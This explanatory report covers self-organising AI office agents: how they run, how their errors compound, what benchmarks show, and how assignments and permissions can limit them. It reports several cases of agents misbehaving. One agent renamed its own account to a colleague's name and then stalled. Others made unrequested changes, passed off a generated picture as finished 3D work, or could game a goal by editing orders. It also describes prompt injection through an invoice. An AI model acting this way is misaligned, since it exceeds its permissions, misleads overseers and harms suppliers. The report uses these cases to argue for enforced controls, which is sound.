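# Self-organising AI agents in office work: how they correct errors, how they can be monitored and who answers for them

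## What self-organising office agents are and how they work

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with a software tool and reading the result. Office agents work with spreadsheets, documents, email, calendars and the business systems that hold a company's orders and payments. A group of agents is self-organising when the agents decide among themselves who does what, without roles that a person assigned in advance. Whoever sets up the group writes the assignment and sees the final result, but in between the agents may take hundreds of actions that nobody watches one by one.

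In an invented example, a company receives 400 supplier invoices a month. On the first working day of each month, it gives a group of agents one assignment: reconcile the invoices with the purchase orders and delivery records, draft a 12-page supplier report for the head of purchasing, and email the suppliers whose invoices do not match. The agents can read the ledger and the order system, write to a shared folder, and send mail from a company address. Nobody tells them which agent should take which invoices or in what order to work.

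### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. It cannot open a ledger or send an email. A second piece of software, the harness, does that for it, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the construction as a sum: large language model plus harness. The harness composes the model's input, calls the tools, keeps track of where the work stands and starts the next turn without a person's help. One turn, on one invoice of the invented company, goes like this:

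1. The harness supplies context: the assignment, notes from earlier turns, and an invoice for €4,920 from a maker of cardboard boxes.
2. The model proposes an action, in this case a search of the order system for the order number on the invoice.
3. The harness carries out the search.
4. The result returns. The order was for 1,200 boxes at €4.00 each, which makes €4,800, and the harness adds this to the context.
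5. A check decides whether to go on. A difference of €120 remains unexplained, so the loop turns again, perhaps with a look at the delivery record. Once the work meets the conditions of the assignment, the run ends.

The model and the harness together make up the agent. The survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) adds four elements to describe the work that someone delegates to the agent. The task states the goal, the limits, the permissions and the conditions for completion. The workspace consists of the files, records, messages and applications that the agent can reach, and other people may change it during the run. The outcome includes the 12-page report, every email sent and every record altered. For verification, a program, a person or another model compares the evidence with the task.

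Xu and colleagues write the relation in two lines, where T is the task, M the model, H the harness, E the workspace, O the outcome, V the verification and t the time of assessment.

(T, E₀) → (τ, Eₜ, Oₜ), by way of M and H

Sₜ = V(T, E₀, τ, Eₜ, Oₜ)

In the first line, the agent starts from the task and the initial workspace and produces a run record τ (the stored sequence of actions, messages and results), a changed workspace and an outcome. In the second line, verification uses all five of these to reach its assessment S. A head of purchasing who reads only the finished report has just the task and the outcome, so she cannot tell whether the agents compared all 400 invoices or stopped at 380 and guessed the rest.

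The run record also needs careful reading, because an entry can mean several things. Xu and colleagues separate an attempted action, an accepted call, a committed effect and a verified effect. When an agent emails the box maker, the action is attempted when the agent issues the send command, the call is accepted when the mail system acknowledges it, the effect is committed when the message has gone out, and the effect is verified when a further check has confirmed the right recipient and amount. An agent that treats the acknowledgement as proof that the later steps happened may report that it informed a supplier who never received anything. If the agent is unsure whether the email went out, it has to inspect the mailbox before trying again, or the supplier may get the same complaint twice.

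The survey also distinguishes work that is over when the agent delivers it from work that stays open because people still have to respond or later events reopen it. Xu and colleagues call this persistence, and it does not depend on how long or difficult the run is. The invented company's assignment stays open even though it ends in a report. The emails invite replies, and when a supplier sends a corrected invoice the following week, a figure in the report is out of date.

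### Three separate properties

"Autonomous" refers to at least three properties of such systems, and an office system can have any one without the other two.

A system works end to end when it takes an assignment to a finished result without a person directing each step. Microsoft's *Follow up on purchase orders by using the Procurement Agent (production-ready preview)* describes one example. If an administrator switches on automatic sending, the agent finds late orders on a schedule, drafts messages to the suppliers and sends them. It is a single agent, so it does not divide the work with others, and the procedure Microsoft describes has no step in which the agent checks its own drafts.

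Self-organisation concerns how a group divides its work. In an invented example, three agents in a law office receive 60 old contracts and agree who reads which. When one turns out to have all the long ones, another takes over part of its share. The agents organise the reading themselves, but a paralegal corrects their notes, decides what comes next and writes the summary. In some intermediate arrangements, one agent, the coordinator, takes on a manager's role by planning the work and assigning roles to the others. In EntCollabBench, a test that Xu and colleagues describe, each agent has only its own department's tools. The instructions give a business goal but not how to reach it, so the agents have to work out which department should do each step.

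Self-correction means that an agent finds and fixes an error in its own work without help from a person. This can happen within a task as small as writing one spreadsheet formula. If an accountant asks for a formula and it returns an error message, the agent rewrites it until it runs. The accountant still gives the instruction for each task.

A buyer therefore needs separate evidence for each property. A demonstration in which an agent completes a whole supplier report does not show whether it would have caught a wrong figure on the way. If anything, self-correction is more necessary when an agent works end to end, because there is no longer a person between steps who would notice the error.

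### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers, who study how computer systems keep delivering correct service, distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a defect in a program, a wrong record or an ambiguous instruction. An error is the part of the system's state that is wrong as a result, and it may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service others receive stops being correct.

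Suppose the invented company had agreed to pay the €120 delivery charge on the box maker's invoice, but a clerk never entered it in the order system. The missing entry is the fault, and it may have no effect for months. The error occurs when the agents reconcile the invoices and list the box maker as having overcharged by €120, though nobody outside the group has noticed anything yet. The failure occurs when the box maker receives an email requesting the return of money that the company owed it.

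Correcting an error takes almost no effort if it happens before the error leads to a failure. Afterwards the company can only take a compensating action, such as sending a second email with an apology. Correcting the error can also leave its cause in place. If an agent corrects the table but nobody corrects the order record, the same accusation will come up with the next delivery. In a group of agents, the chain can also start over. The agent that drafts the report receives the table from the agent that built it, so a wrong line in the table is a fault in the drafting agent's input. This particular error is also silent, meaning that it triggers no warning and the output looks finished, with every formula calculating and all 12 pages full.

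Real systems can have equally plain faults. When the Procurement Agent groups its emails by supplier and the supplier's file contains several addresses, none marked as preferred, it picks one arbitrarily, according to Microsoft. Microsoft also says the default search for unconfirmed orders covers deliveries due in the next 60 days, yet the criteria it lists select orders whose requested date has already passed. That may be a slip in prerelease documentation, but an administrator who relied on the description would expect a warning before the delivery date and might get it after.

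### From AutoGPT to the office products of late 2026

The practice of giving a model a goal and running it in a loop became widely known after Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. The user typed in a name, a role and an objective with up to five sub-goals. The program, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, split the objective into smaller tasks and worked through them. It often attempted the same subtask again, which developers blamed on its failure to remember what it had already done. It also relied on its own feedback, so one mistake could lead to another.

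Role-based teams appeared in the same year. Xu and colleagues describe MetaGPT as a system in which agents pass requirements and designs to each other through a shared message pool. AutoGen arranges role-based exchanges among agents, tools and people. Teams like these are not self-organising in the sense above, because a person set their roles beforehand. Harnesses meanwhile improved where AutoGPT had been weakest. InfiAgent, a research system, stores plans, intermediate results and tool outputs in a directory for each task, so it can resume an interrupted job. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code now support work over several days, if someone has set up the surrounding software suitably.

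By late 2026 agents were common in office software. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million of them in Agent 365, its product for keeping track of agents, between the product's launch in May and 17 November. This is the seller's own count of registrations, and it does not show how many of those agents complete any work without human help.

Three of Microsoft's products show how much the answer varies. Copilot Cowork is generally available for work accounts, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*. The user describes a task and Cowork returns a result, such as a financial close package, an example given by Jared Spataro, who runs Microsoft's marketing for AI at work, in IT-Online's *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (2026). Cowork breaks the request into steps, searches the company's files and messages and creates the documents without a person,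 and it can start on a schedule. It stops for approval before it sends an email or books a meeting. How often it stops is less clear, because Microsoft's documentation from the preview period first promises that the user approves each action, then refers to approval for sensitive actions. Microsoft also offers a button that remembers an approval for the rest of the conversation. If the invented company had 30 mismatched invoices, the user might therefore have to make 30 decisions or only one.

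The Procurement Agent comes closest to the invented example, though it follows up on orders rather than reconciling invoices and was still in preview when Microsoft described it. It runs as a scheduled job, finds orders that are late or that the supplier has not confirmed, and uses the order data to draft an email about each one. A person then edits and sends the drafts, unless automatic sending, which is off by default, is turned on. Automatic messages come from the agent's own address and must carry a footer, where Microsoft suggests mentioning the help of AI. Microsoft's *Explain the capabilities of the Supplier Communications Agent* describes a related feature for incoming mail. It sorts suppliers' requests, extracts the changes they ask for and suggests updates to the order, but leaves a message to a person when the message's intent is unclear.

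Autopilot needs the least prompting of the three. Microsoft (2026) introduced it in June as Scout, an always-on agent that has its own identity and acts without a new prompt each time. Tom's Hardware reported the name change in *Microsoft revamps Copilot with new tools, support for frontier models*. Autopilot schedules meetings, prepares materials, blocks time for deadlines and points out stalled decisions, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots* (2026). It can also coordinate a supplier check and ask colleagues for missing information, according to Computertrends' *Microsoft chce z Copilota udělat „nový operační systém pro práci“* (2026). In November 2026 it was still in early access.

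Microsoft presents each of these as one agent working for a user. The closest it comes to a group of agents is Copilot Workspaces, also in early access, where people and their agents pursue a common goal with shared context (Davis, 2026, *Nadella Puts AI at the Center of Workplace Collaboration*). *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l’agente che lavora senza prompt* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Space and Anthropic's Whiteboard and Sheets as similar. A shared space gives agents somewhere to divide up work, but it takes experiments to show whether they divide it well.

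A company that wants a real version of the supplier report in our invented example has to assemble the system itself. Whether it should do so depends on three questions. The first is what self-correction requires. The agents' table and the order system both record an overcharge by the box maker, so rereading the table will not reveal the €120 error. The agents need other evidence, early enough to correct it. The second is how people and programs can monitor a run of several hundred actions and stop it before the agents send the wrong email. The third is who answers for the agents.

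The third question is who answers for the agents. Xu and colleagues write that an agent is "accountable for the result". This describes what verification measures, but a supplier with a grievance can get neither an apology nor money from software. TecnoAndroid reports that Microsoft gives each Autopilot agent a named person responsible for it, records the agent's actions under its own identity and lets the IT department block it. Computertrends adds that Microsoft has yet to prove how far such safeguards prevent errors, unwanted actions or data leaks. Naming a responsible person also does not settle whether that person could have known about the missing delivery charge, or who bears the cost if the supplier stops delivering.

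## Deciding which office work to hand over

Before the first run, whoever will answer for the agents has to decide what work to give them. That depends on how often agents finish that kind of work correctly, how long a person needs to check it, and how much harm a mistake would do if nobody noticed it. Published tests help mostly with the first point, and even there a headline score can mislead badly.

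### What agents complete in tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading, which lets researchers compare systems. The early reference point for office work was TheAgentCompany, a simulated company from 2024 in which the best agents completed 24 to 30% of their tasks. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, which introduces a newer test. They built file systems for five fictional employees, with 20,476 files in total, and included old drafts and ambiguous folder names. The agents had to find the files each task needed.

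*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 requests, each suitable for a junior employee, selected from 1,715 that office workers proposed. *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which several files have to agree, such as a workbook and the report that quotes it. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). A later score appears on LLM Stats' *APEX-Agents* page, which collects results from elsewhere.

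GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover more than office work. GDPval is OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that clients had already bought from freelancers, mostly design, video and other visual work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how both work, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results for the Remote Labor Index.

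| Test | Tasks | Grading | Models | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCowork, Liu and colleagues, October 2026 | 240: presentations, documents, spreadsheets and multi-file work | Programs check the files; where layout matters, a model's visual grade counts for 30% | Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3, each in four harnesses | 42.25 out of 100 overall, 30.62 on multi-file work (GLM 5.3 in Claude Code) |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026 | 100, averaging 2.32 human hours | Programs check about 22 points per task | Five Chinese models | 17.91 out of 100 (GLM-5.2); people 27.79 |
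| Workspace-Bench, Tang and colleagues, May 2026 | 388 in five simulated workspaces | An agent judges about 19 criteria per task | Seven models in four harnesses | About 60% of criteria (GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent); people with tools 80.7% |
| APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues and LLM Stats | 480, averaging 2 human hours | A model checks answers against a list of facts | Eight in January 2026, three in the later listing | 24.0% in January (Gemini 3 Flash), 33.5% in June (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
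| GDPval, Brand and Burnham | 1,320, averaging 7 human hours | Experts compare the model's work with a professional's | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | 74% wins or ties in February 2026 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Remote Labor Index, Center for AI Safety | 240, averaging 29 human hours | People compare the agent's work with a professional's | Most recently Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 15.8% at least as good, in July 2026 (Fable 5) |

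The numbers in the last column measure different things. The scores from Liu and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues average partial credit over all tasks, so 42.25 does not mean that the agent finished 42% of them. Tang and colleagues count the criteria that an agent meets, and an agent could meet most of them in every report and still never produce one fit to send. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring what a manager wants to know, because it counts whole projects that people judged at least as good as the professional's.

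Strict marking also lowers some scores. In OmegaUse-OfficeVal, a file that fails a single usability check, such as by not opening, gets zero for the whole task. The human score of 27.79 uses the best of at least two attempts by recruited workers, and even their best attempts got zero on 29% of the tasks. GLM-5.2's score was about 64% of the human score. Zhou and colleagues tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it is unknown how the strongest systems compare.

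Several of these results are already old for such a fast-moving field. LLM Stats lists only three models for APEX-Agents, and newer models have probably scored above 33.5%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety now reports 15.8%, while Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% and dates the latest results to July 2026.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is a newer ranking based on the GDPval tasks, but it cannot replace the 74% because its blind comparisons are only between models, with no human work included. Claude Opus 5.5 led in November 2026 with an Elo rating of 1866. Elo, the rating method used in chess, turns wins and losses into points. Under its usual formula, Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating Artificial Analysis fixed at 1600. The ranking does not measure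 how often either model's work is good enough to use.

### Single documents and whole workflows

According to Brand and Burnham, the top scores in February 2026 were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, all from models of roughly the same generation. Part of the gap arises because models handle video and 3D drawings worse than text, but that does not explain why the top score on APEX-Agents, which is almost entirely text, is so far below the one on GDPval.

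One reason is how much the agent has to find out for itself. A GDPval task comes with only the relevant files, whereas the folders in APEX-Agents also contain duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients. Xu and colleagues use "openness" for the extent to which an agent has to discover the relevant objects, information and rules as it works. In Workspace-Bench, which is open in this sense, agents met 57.6% of the criteria on easy tasks and 40.5% on hard ones, which required them to trace file versions or combine different types of file.

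GDPval's results also depend on its grading, in which an expert compares two pieces of work and picks the better one or calls a tie. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether these experts judged the work as a paying customer would or went by appearances. A supplier report with one wrong total could win if the other report looked worse.

Scores may be too high when a model does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, a newer model, while people accepted 6.25%. It still ranked the models almost correctly. The error may well be smaller in APEX-Agents, because checking a list of facts is easier than judging an architect's drawing.

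EvoCowork offers the cleanest comparison because it uses the same model and harness throughout. GLM 5.3 in Claude Code scored 49.16 on presentations, 42.48 on documents and 46.76 on spreadsheets, but only 30.62 on tasks that required several files (nearly six on average). The main reason for the drop seems to be that more files give an agent more chances to make ordinary mistakes. Contradictions between the files seem to explain little of it. Liu and colleagues found such contradictions in only six of the 240 tasks, which is at most a tenth of the multi-file tasks, but found wrong facts or calculations in 134.

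Getting better at single files did not help with the larger tasks either. Liu and colleagues used ACE, a method that rewrites an agent's working notes based on feedback, and gave feedback only on single-file tasks. The agent's score on new single-file tasks rose by 4.90 points. Its score on multi-file tasks rose by 0.03 points, far less than the 0.37-point difference between two runs of the unchanged agent. This is one run with one model, but it suggests that a company's agents can get better at spreadsheets without getting better at multi-file work such as the monthly report.

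The harness can matter even more than these differences between tasks. On multi-file work, GLM 5.3 scored 30.62 in Claude Code and 6.88 in OpenCode, another harness. A published score therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness, and an office product that uses the same model may do much better or much worse. Multi-file work remains difficult even for newer models. Liu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra, on the hardest multi-file tasks in the same harness, and all five scored between 3.54 and 6.06.

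### How errors compound

Suppose an assignment takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps fail independently of each other. The probability that all of them succeed is then

pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 50-step assignment without an error in 0.99⁵⁰ of its runs, or about 61%.

An agent that repairs its own errors is much more likely to complete a long task correctly. If it catches and repairs half its errors, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and the chance of finishing 50 steps with no unrepaired error is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. If it repairs nine tenths, the chance is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. These repair rates are assumed, not measured, but the calculation shows why a less accurate agent with good checks can outperform a more accurate one without them.

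An experiment by Zhou and colleagues is consistent with this. They restricted an agent built on the model Kimi K2.6 either to clicking and typing in office programs or to writing code that changes the files. On the office tasks of OSWorld, an older test with mostly short tasks, the agent scored 68.90 by clicking and typing and 55.62 by writing code. On OmegaUse-OfficeVal, it scored 0.78 by clicking and typing and 14.41 by writing code. The researchers attribute the worse result for clicking partly to small errors that accumulate over long chains of clicks. Because the two tests are scored differently, the change in which method did better is stronger evidence than the size of the drop.

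The steps of a real assignment are rarely independent. In the invented company, an agent might apply one reading of the rule for delivery charges to 50 invoices, so that it gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. If it has a 1% chance of misreading the rule, 99% of runs are free of errors, compared with 61% if each invoice had an independent 1% chance of error. Both cases average half a wrong invoice per run, but independent errors would mostly come one at a time, while the shared error leads to 50 unfounded complaints in a single month.

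Errors can also cause further errors, as when one agent drafts a report from another's faulty table. If each step has a 99% chance of success when all earlier steps were correct, the formula still gives the correct share of error-free runs. The other runs contain more errors than the formula implies, because one error tends to lead to others.

The figures with repair are the most fragile, because they depend on a checker noticing the worker's errors, and two models may have the same blind spots. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when two models from different companies failed the same task, they had at least one identical error in 71% of cases, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells AI data and evaluations, and its figure does not measure how often one model overlooks another's mistakes. Still, suppose that the checker would make half of the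 errors itself and never notices those, but catches 90% of the rest. It then catches 45% of all errors, and the 95% figure for 50 steps falls to about 76%.

If errors compound, longer tasks should be harder. That assumption underlies the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by how long a task it can reliably complete, counted in human working time. The evidence from office work and freelance projects is mixed. In OmegaUse-OfficeVal, scores fell as the human time rose. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with human time, and it decided against calculating a time horizon. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can do some programming in minutes that would take a person hours. The tasks in OmegaUse-OfficeVal are much more alike, so length may be a fair guide to difficulty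 within one type of work but a poor one across types.

### A delegation decision in numbers

In an invented example, a clerk at the company needs 120 minutes to reconcile 40 invoices by hand and write up the differences. If the agents do it, the clerk spends 25 minutes reviewing their work. He accepts it 60% of the time and otherwise redoes it by hand, which adds an average of 0.4 × 120 = 48 minutes. Errors he misses take another 30 minutes on average to fix, for example if one batch in 20 contains an error that takes ten hours to sort out. The total is 25 + 48 + 30 = 103 minutes, 17 fewer than doing the work by hand.

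In general, let H be the time by hand, R the review time, L the expected loss from undetected errors and s the share of results that the reviewer accepts:

expected time with agents = R + (1 − s)H + L

expected saving = sH − R − L

The agents save time if s is greater than (R + L)/H. Here that is 55/120, so the break-even success rate is about 46%.

| Input | Assumed value | Saving if the input is a fifth less favourable | Value at which the saving disappears |
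|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 46% |
| Time by hand | 120 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Loss from undetected errors | 30 minutes | 11 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Review time | 25 minutes | 12 minutes | 42 minutes |

The success rate and the time by hand affect the result most when each quantity changes by the same percentage. The company already knows how long its clerk takes, so it needs to find out the success rate. The loss from undetected errors should be considered separately because it has no upper limit. If one batch in ten contains the ten-hour error, the expected loss is 60 minutes and delegation takes 13 minutes longer than doing the work by hand. If the expected loss exceeds 95 minutes, delegation takes longer even if the clerk accepts every draft.

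The company can estimate the success rate by running the agents on past months for which it has a reliable reconciliation that the agents cannot access. It cannot take the rate from any of the benchmarks, because its invoices, harness and standard of acceptance are different. Twenty trials are too few, since 12 acceptable results would give a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 81%, with the break-even rate well inside it. With 60 acceptable results in 100 trials, the interval narrows to between 50 and 70%.

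The calculation pessimistically assumes that the clerk starts again by hand after every failure. If the clerk can fix a rejected draft in 40 minutes, the expected total falls from 103 minutes to 71. More review can also help. If checking for 40 minutes instead of 25 reduces the loss from undetected errors from 30 minutes to 10, the original total falls from 103 minutes to 98. However, the total would rise if it included the time for writing the assignment and, where the work stays open after delivery, for dealing with replies.

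It also leaves out the price of the agents. In OmegaUse-OfficeVal, GLM-5.2 cost $1.48 per task, 22% of the estimated market price of $6.86 for a person's work. A fee in that proportion would equal 26 minutes of the clerk's time, turning the 17-minute saving into a nine-minute loss. Qwen3.7-Plus scored almost as well for $0.22 per task, the equivalent of about four minutes. The human prices come from China, and in countries with higher wages the same fees would equal less working time. Higher fees do not guarantee better work. In Toloka's test, Fable 5 came first at $4.24 per task, while Opus 4.7 cost $7.22 and scored lower.

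A decision not to hand over a task need not be final. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to study AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that performance mostly improves continuously across many tasks and rarely jumps on just a few. The findings are preliminary, and this pattern may not hold for long runs with business systems. If it does, a task with a 40% success rate today is worth another trial with the next model.

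### Criteria for choosing tasks

A task is a good candidate for handing over when a person can check the result much faster than produce it, using evidence that the agents did not write. Reconciling invoices meets this condition reasonably well, because a clerk can compare the total with the ledger and look up a sample of individual orders, though he would still miss an agreement that nobody entered. An explanation of why a supplier keeps delivering late is harder to check, because doing so properly may mean repeating the inquiry. The check also has to go beyond how the result looks. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The picture should have come from a 3D model, but the model was untextured and malformed, which a person could discover only by opening the 3D file.

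Reversibility matters because agents sometimes do things nobody requested. Liu and colleagues recorded privacy problems or unrequested changes of scope in about 26 of the 240 tasks for their best combination of model and harness. If an agent makes an unwanted change to a copy of a spreadsheet, the clerk can restore the old version in a minute. He cannot recall an email that a supplier has read, and he may not be able to recover a payment.

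The third criterion is how much harm a silent error would do, which depends more on where the error ends up than on how difficult the step was. The missing €120 delivery charge does little harm in a table that the head of purchasing skims, but much more in an email to the supplier. An average over many invoices doesn't show this difference, so the company should estimate the loss from the worst plausible error as well as the typical one.

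These criteria can favour handing over some parts of an assignment but not others, so it makes sense to decide part by part. For the supplier report, the agents could reconcile the invoices, draft the 12 pages and prepare the emails. A buyer would check each disputed amount against the contract before sending anything. With 30 mismatched invoices, this might take an hour a month.

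## Writing the assignment and setting permissions

The invented company has decided to let agents reconcile its invoices, draft the supplier report and prepare the emails. It now has to write an assignment that defines what counts as finished work. It also has to set permissions in the ledger, the order system and the mail system to limit the damage if the agents misread the assignment or ignore part of it.

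### The four parts of an assignment

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write an assignment as

S = (G, I, A, B)

G is the goal, stated as a test that the final result either passes or fails. I stands for the invariants, which are conditions that must stay true. A is the set of authorised actions, and B is the budget. For the supplier report, the company might write:

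- Goal: by the end of the second working day, the table has a line for each of the 400 invoices, marked "matches", "differs" with the amount, or "open" with a question for purchasing. The shared folder contains a 12-page draft report whose totals agree with the table. The outbox contains a draft email for each disputed invoice.
- Conditions that must stay true: the ledger, orders and delivery records remain unchanged. Every disputed amount refers to an invoice and an order. No supplier's email contains another supplier's prices.
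- Authorised actions: read the ledger, orders, delivery records and contracts, edit files in one shared folder, and place emails in an outbox from which only a buyer can send them. Anything else needs permission.
- Budget: 1,500 tool calls, €60 in model fees and 40 draft emails, counted for the whole group.

The conditions and the list of actions are necessary because agents can reach a goal in ways that nobody wants. If the goal were only that all invoices match their orders, an agent could achieve it by editing the orders. Wang and colleagues would classify this as completing the task but breaking its policy, because complying with the policy also requires that every action is authorised and every condition holds. They count a run that stops early as a safe termination if the assignment provides for it, for instance by letting the agent hand a question to a person.

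The company therefore has to say when the agents should stop and ask:

- If an invoice includes a charge that the order does not mention, mark it "open" and ask purchasing before calling it an overcharge.
- If more than 40 invoices do not match, stop preparing emails and report the number.
- If nobody answers a question within four hours, leave that invoice open and continue with the others.

The rule about unmentioned charges would catch the box maker's unrecorded €120 delivery charge. The rule about 40 invoices is meant to catch a misreading that affects many invoices at once, because a normal month has only about 30 mismatches.

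Wang and colleagues describe setting such a contract before the run starts, so that the standard for acceptance stays the same when the plan changes. Otherwise, agents that cannot find 20 of the orders might decide that the job covers only the other 380 invoices. Wang and colleagues judged that a contract or scope rule of this kind could have addressed the error in 67% of 95 failed runs, though they did not rerun any of them to check.

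### The renamed account

One run from TheAgentCompany, the simulated company from 2024, shows what such rules are for. An agent built on Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent could reach him through the company chat, where its account had administrator rights.

According to Wang and colleagues' review of the run record, the agent opened the user management page with its second browser action. Seven actions later, it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name. It guessed two web addresses and tried two web searches, all without success. Then it opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and began its question with "Hi Alex". After that, it reported 81 times that it was waiting for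 Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes with no repository, no server and the account still under the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues suggest a scope rule, a recipient check and a rule against stalling. The wording and numbers in the table below are invented.

| What the agent did | Line in the assignment | Limit in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed its account | Read the user directory, but do not change any account. | The agent's chat account has no administrator rights. |
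| Wrote to Mike Chen | Send the question to Alex Turner's account and check the recipient first. | The message tool refuses any account other than the one in the assignment. |
| Waited for 81 turns | If there is no reply after ten minutes, stop and report this. | The harness hands the run to a person after three identical waiting turns. |

Each limit deals with only one of the mistakes. Without administrator rights, the agent might still have written to Mike Chen. The recipient check has to use a fixed account number rather than the displayed name, because after the renaming a check by name would have let the agent send the question to itself. The rule against stalling would not have helped the agent find the repository, but a person could have given it the location after three waiting turns.

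Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agent with these controls, so it might still have found another bad shortcut. A limit on the total number of actions would have helped little, because of the agent's 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent, and both came before the long wait.

### Why an instruction is weaker than an enforced limit

An instruction such as "do not change any account" is part of the text the model reads. The model may overlook it during a long task or follow other text instead, such as an instruction in a supplier's invoice to update the supplier's bank details. Planting instructions in material an agent will read is called prompt injection. In InjecAgent, an older test that Wang and colleagues cite, prompt injection succeeded against a GPT-4 agent in 24% of 1,054 cases.

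An enforced limit applies even if the model misunderstands the assignment. When an agent tries to change a record in the order system, the system checks the permissions on the agent's account and blocks the change if they don't allow it. A payment system can likewise reject transfers above a ceiling, a mail system can hold messages until a buyer releases them, and a file system can restrict an agent to one folder.

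The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends limits of this kind over instructions in prompts, especially for risky actions. If an agent should not use a tool, the organisation should block the tool rather than tell the agent not to use it. An executive of Basware, which sells invoicing software, says in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* that "instructions are not a control." In his example, the finance system lets an agent read a supplier's record but blocks it from changing the bank details. He has a commercial interest, but his argument applies whichever product a company uses.

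Enforced limits cover only what someone thought to include in the rules. Suppose an agent could send email itself and demanded €120 from the box maker. It would have valid access, use an approved address and stay within its email limit, but the message would still be wrong. Infosecurity Magazine notes generally that valid permissions do not make every action appropriate. The company therefore still needs written instructions for matters of judgement, such as what counts as an overcharge, and a person to check disputed amounts.

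### Separate identities and limited access

The simplest way to connect an agent to a business system is to give it an employee's login. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns against this, as @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports. If the invented company's agents used the clerk's login, the order system would record everything they did as the clerk's work. The agents would also get all the clerk's rights, including those unrelated to invoices.

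IMDA recommends that every agent have its own identity. The organisation should link this identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department and keep it in a central register. The system should also record whether the agent is acting on its own or for a particular user. People who delegate work should not be able to give an agent more access than they have. IMDA also recommends least privilege, which means giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires.

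Least privilege is difficult to apply to self-organising agents because nobody knows beforehand which of them will need which access. Giving every agent all the access any of them might need would leave each with far more than it uses. The company could instead attach access to the work. Whichever agent took on the emails would have access to the outbox until the drafts were finished, and could not pass that access to another agent. Current identity systems may not support this well. According to IMDA, they have trouble with agents that start other agents or act for several users with different rights.

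Access should also expire. @IT reports that NIST is concerned about long-lived access keys, since anyone who finds one in a settings file or a log can use it. NIST suggests short-lived, narrow access for agents that run only briefly. The invented company could let all access expire at the end of the second working day. Suppliers will still be replying the following week, so an agent that handles their replies will need a new permission, perhaps covering only the disputed invoices.

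Approvals can also outlast the work. In Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, permission to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run a command lasts for the project or for that command, according to IMDA. CodeBuddy can still prompt for approval again if a later command looks suspicious. In an office, a permanent approval to email one supplier about one invoice would be hard to justify.

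Official guidance is consistent with most of this but leaves important details open. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), released in February 2026, sets out NIST's plan for a project on the subject. The draft consists largely of questions, including how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. NIST followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten principles include a distinct identity traceable to whoever launched the agent, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a record that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that existing standards do not yet satisfy all ten, and a practice guide is still to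 come.

Singapore's framework is more detailed, and IMDA revised it in May. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

### Caps on many small actions

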